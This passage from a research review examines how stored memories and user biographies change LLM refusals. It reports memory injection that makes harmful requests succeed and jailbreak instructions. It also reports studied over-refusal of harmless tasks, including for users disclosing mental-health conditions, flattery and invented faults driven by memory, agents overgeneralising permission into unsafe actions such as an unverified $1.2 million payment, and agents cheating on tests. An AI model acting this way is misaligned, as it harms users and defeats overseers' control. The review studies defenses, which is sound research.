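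This fits the idea that memories make a request seem more innocent to the model, much as steering the user persona did in Llama 2. But any friendly text about hiking might make a prompt look more ordinary, and the researchers did not test unrelated text of the same length. They also do not report whether the requests that moved furthest were the ones the model answered.

### A reminder before the answer

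The researchers propose leaving the memories in place and adding a warning. A language model reads the request and the retrieved memories and flags any memories that might make the request seem acceptable. It then writes a reminder of two to four sentences telling the assistant not to let personal information excuse a harmful request. The assistant receives this reminder before it answers.

The method was tested on GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems. The harmful requests succeeded 23.13% of the time with the stateless assistant. The recall score in the table measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the assistant's answers to ordinary questions about past conversations match the correct ones.

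| Memory system | Attack success rate | Recall score |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.73% → 19.63% | 44.18 → 44.94 |
| MemU | 28.46% → 19.40% | 34.71 → 34.05 |
| A-Mem | 29.66% → 24.14% | 29.95 → 21.16 |

A-Mem lost more than a quarter of its recall score. The main text of the paper gives the final score as 24.38, but that is also A-Mem's original score on another measure, so the appendix's figure of 21.16 is more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues suggest that the format of A-Mem's memories may explain the loss. A-Mem stores each memory with keywords, tags and a description of its context, and this extra text perhaps makes the model that flags memories more likely to flag them.

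With MemOS and MemU, the rate fell below the stateless assistant's rate of about 23%. If the reminder only cancelled the effect of the memories, the rate should have returned to that level. The further drop suggests that the reminder makes the assistant more cautious in general.

The results for individual categories support this. With MemOS, the reminder reduced the success rate of requests about abuse from 47.2% to 37.8%, although the rate with memory was already below the stateless assistant's 52%. For financial crime, memory had raised the rate from 6.0% to 17.8%, and the reminder brought it down only to 10.5%. On the tailored requests with A-Mem, the reminder brought all ten users below their stateless rates, and the average was about 15%, compared with 28% for the stateless assistant.

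This is partly because the instructions for writing the reminder require it to include a long list of subjects that call for refusal, whatever the memories contain. The list includes expressions of hopelessness and distress, even when the user is only describing how they feel. The assistant could therefore refuse someone in Deborah's position when she talks about her grief. The recall test would not reveal this because it covers only facts from earlier conversations.

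Guo and colleagues do not report two tests that would help. Giving the same reminder to a stateless assistant would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to memory. Giving the personalised assistant harmless requests that look dangerous, like those in the legal study, would show how often the reminder makes it refuse people who need help.

### A rerun on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so PS-Bench provides little evidence about the assistants people use now. The only published rerun on newer models seems to be in *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested three memory systems from PS-Bench and the memory of the agent OpenClaw.

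With memory, the attack success rate rose from zero to 11.2–14.0% on GPT-5.1, from zero to 17.5–22.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 2.0% to 8.3–11.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues describe the memories as planted by a malicious user to make a later request look legitimate. This is a form of profile injection, and the assistant cannot distinguish such memories from genuine ones.

The rerun's baseline for GPT-4o-mini without memory is a success rate of 2.5%, far below the 23.13% that Guo and colleagues reported. The rerun used a different judge, Llama Guard, which could explain a lower rate. But a stricter judge should also have lowered the rates with memory, and those match the original figures to within rounding for the three memory systems tested in both studies. The rates with and without memory may therefore come from different judges, which would exaggerate the difference between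 them. If the newer models' figures have the same problem, their increases are also too large. The rerun makes it plausible that memory weakens refusals in newer models, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a filter, MemGate, that changes which memories the assistant sees. It adjusts the usual cosine similarity between the request's embedding *q* and each memory's embedding *v*. MemGate first uses a small neural network to produce a list *g* of numbers between 0 and 1, based on both the request and the memory. It then calculates

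*S* = *q* · (*v* ⊙ *g*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v* ⊙ *g*‖),

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A number near 0 in *g* removes that part of the memory from the comparison. For Audrey's request about fire, the filter might suppress whatever her hikes and the request have in common, so that the hikes no longer rank among the closest memories. The researchers trained the network on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a request with one suitable and one unsuitable memory.

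On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, MemGate reduced the success rate from 16.8% to 4.4%, while a recall score rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. Unlike the reminder, MemGate does not tell the assistant to refuse. The success rate with MemGate stayed a little above the 2.5% reported without memory, as expected if MemGate removed most of the harmful influence without adding general caution. The 2.5% baseline is doubtful, but the fall from 16.8% does not depend on it.

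### A short biography with the opposite effect

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, March 2026) used AgentHarm, a set of 176 multi-step tasks that agents carry out with tools. Each task has a harmful and a harmless version. Eight models attempted both versions, then attempted the harmful one again with jailbreak instructions to ignore ethical concerns and avoid the usual refusal phrases.

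The user's message came in three forms. The first contained only the task. The second began with a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. The third added a sentence to that biography in which the user disclosed an unspecified mental-health condition.

GPT-4o scored how much of each task the agent completed. The table shows the average scores for five of the models, rounded to whole percentages, with no biography, with the biography alone, and with both the biography and the disclosure.

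| Model | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks | Harmful tasks with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 78 → 79 → 76 | 39 → 32 → 29 | 85 → 83 → 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77 → 75 → 75 | 52 → 47 → 45 | 56 → 52 → 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 → 79 → 77 | 23 → 24 → 22 | 23 → 28 → 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 → 56 → 52 | 10 → 8 → 9 | 24 → 17 → 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 → 74 → 69 | 14 → 11 → 10 | 13 → 7 → 5 |

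All eight models completed less of the harmful work, and refused more often, when given the biography and disclosure than when given neither. DeepSeek's refusals rose from 47.7% to 61.9%, and GPT-5.2's from 48.9% to 59.1%, but most changes were small. After correction for multiple comparisons, the fall in harmful completion was statistically significant only for DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

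There is even less evidence that the mental-health sentence itself reduced harm. Adding it to the biography made no significant difference on harmful tasks for any model, and the biography alone made a significant difference only for DeepSeek. Overall, the study is evidence that personal information has a modest effect on some models.

Several models lost more on harmless tasks than they gained in safety. With the biography and disclosure, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 14.9 points on harmless tasks and by 1.1 on harmful ones. It refused 46.0% of the harmless tasks, up from 27.8%. GPT-5.2's score on harmless tasks fell by 10.4 points, but its refusals did not rise significantly, so part of the drop may be because it did the tasks less well. The scores of DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Flash fell more on harmful tasks than on harmless ones, which is a more useful pattern.

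Users who mention a mental-health condition may get worse help with ordinary work. Yildirim tested two other disclosures, a chronic illness and a physical disability, on three models. Neither significantly changed scores on harmless tasks compared with the biography alone, whereas the mental-health sentence lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.6 and 5.0 points. These two drops were not significant in the main analysis of all eight models because it used a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. The models may be biased against people with mental-health conditions, but Yildirim also suggests that a safety filter may react to the words, or that the model may treat the user as vulnerable and take more care.

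The jailbreak removed the benefit for some models. DeepSeek refused nothing, whatever user information it was given, and its scores stayed above 83%. Gemini 3 Pro refused more tasks with a biography than without one but completed more harmful work, so it must have got further with the tasks it accepted. Gemini 3 Flash and the three Claude models, by contrast, completed significantly less with the biography and disclosure. A biography is therefore not a dependable defence, since an attacker can add a jailbreak or leave the biography out.

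### Why the two studies disagree

Newer models cannot fully explain the difference in results, because DeepSeek 3.2 appears in both studies. Memories at least doubled its rate of harmful answers in PS-Bench, but a biography reduced its harmful task score from 38.9% to 32.1% in Yildirim's test.

A more likely reason is how the personal information relates to the request. PS-Bench's software searches for memories that resemble each request, so it tends to find whatever might explain why the user is asking. The biography is the same for every task and doesn't explain why the user would ask for any of them. Neither an interest in films nor a mental-health condition makes a request for help with fraud look more innocent. The condition might affect the answer to a question about self-harm, though, because the model could take it as a reason to be supportive and give an answer it should withhold.

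The position of the information also differs, which may matter here, as it may have with the lawyers' claims. Yildirim's biography is part of the user's own message, whereas PS-Bench's software gives the model the memories as background, with an invitation to use them where appropriate.

The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A chatbot fails in PS-Bench by giving one harmful answer, whereas an agent has to complete several steps to get a high score on AgentHarm. Anything that distracts the agent or makes it stop halfway lowers its score, even if it started the task.

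Neither study varied the information's relevance and position separately. A clearer test would give the same models the same harmful requests, with relevant or irrelevant information placed in either the user's message or the background. If relevance is the main cause, hiking memories should make Audrey's request about fire more likely to succeed wherever they are placed, and a love of films should not.

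More recent work shows that memories can push a model in opposite directions depending on what they contain. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models write notes after conversations with users. Some users had described a painful event and asked for kindness. Others had suffered because someone approved their work without checking it, and wanted honest criticism. The models then received these notes in new conversations and were asked to judge the users' work.

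With a request for kindness in memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of cases, up from 21% without memory. With a request for criticism in memory, Claude Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent faults in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. These tests did not involve harmful requests, but they make it less surprising that personal information increased refusals in one study and reduced them in another.

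### Permission that spreads to other tasks

Liang and colleagues also found that harmless memories can make newer models take dangerous actions without a harmful request. In their first experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied that there was no need to keep asking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions.

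In a new session, the agent received the note along with a much more serious task. In one case, it sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions like this less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of attempts and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The researchers designed the tasks to expose this problem, so the rates do not show how often unsafe actions would happen in ordinary use.

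Notes often left out the circumstances in which the user had given permission. Suppose that acting without confirmation is right only in situation *c*₀, such as tidying up old files. An agent that follows its notes exactly will never act wrongly if the note mentions *c*₀. If the note says only "do not ask for confirmation", the agent acts wrongly in every other situation, so its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to

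*P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀),

the probability that the new situation *x* is a different one. A model that rated 599 of these notes judged 93% of them broader than what the user had said. The memory writer turned a remark about one chore into a general rule, much as it can turn an unverified job title into a fact.

The newest models were not consistently safer. In another experiment, agents repaired ten outdated software tests and kept notes on how they did it. They then took a benchmark whose tests contradicted the written requirements, so they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. But when Fable 5 had memories of users asking for honest criticism, it found non-existent faults in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory.

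More careful notes would probably help, but they might not be enough. When Liang and colleagues gave the agents the full transcript of the coding chore, which included the original circumstances, instead of a note, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of attempts. Some tasks had the agent work through a batch of already reviewed decisions that included one harmful item. On these, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either the transcript or the note.
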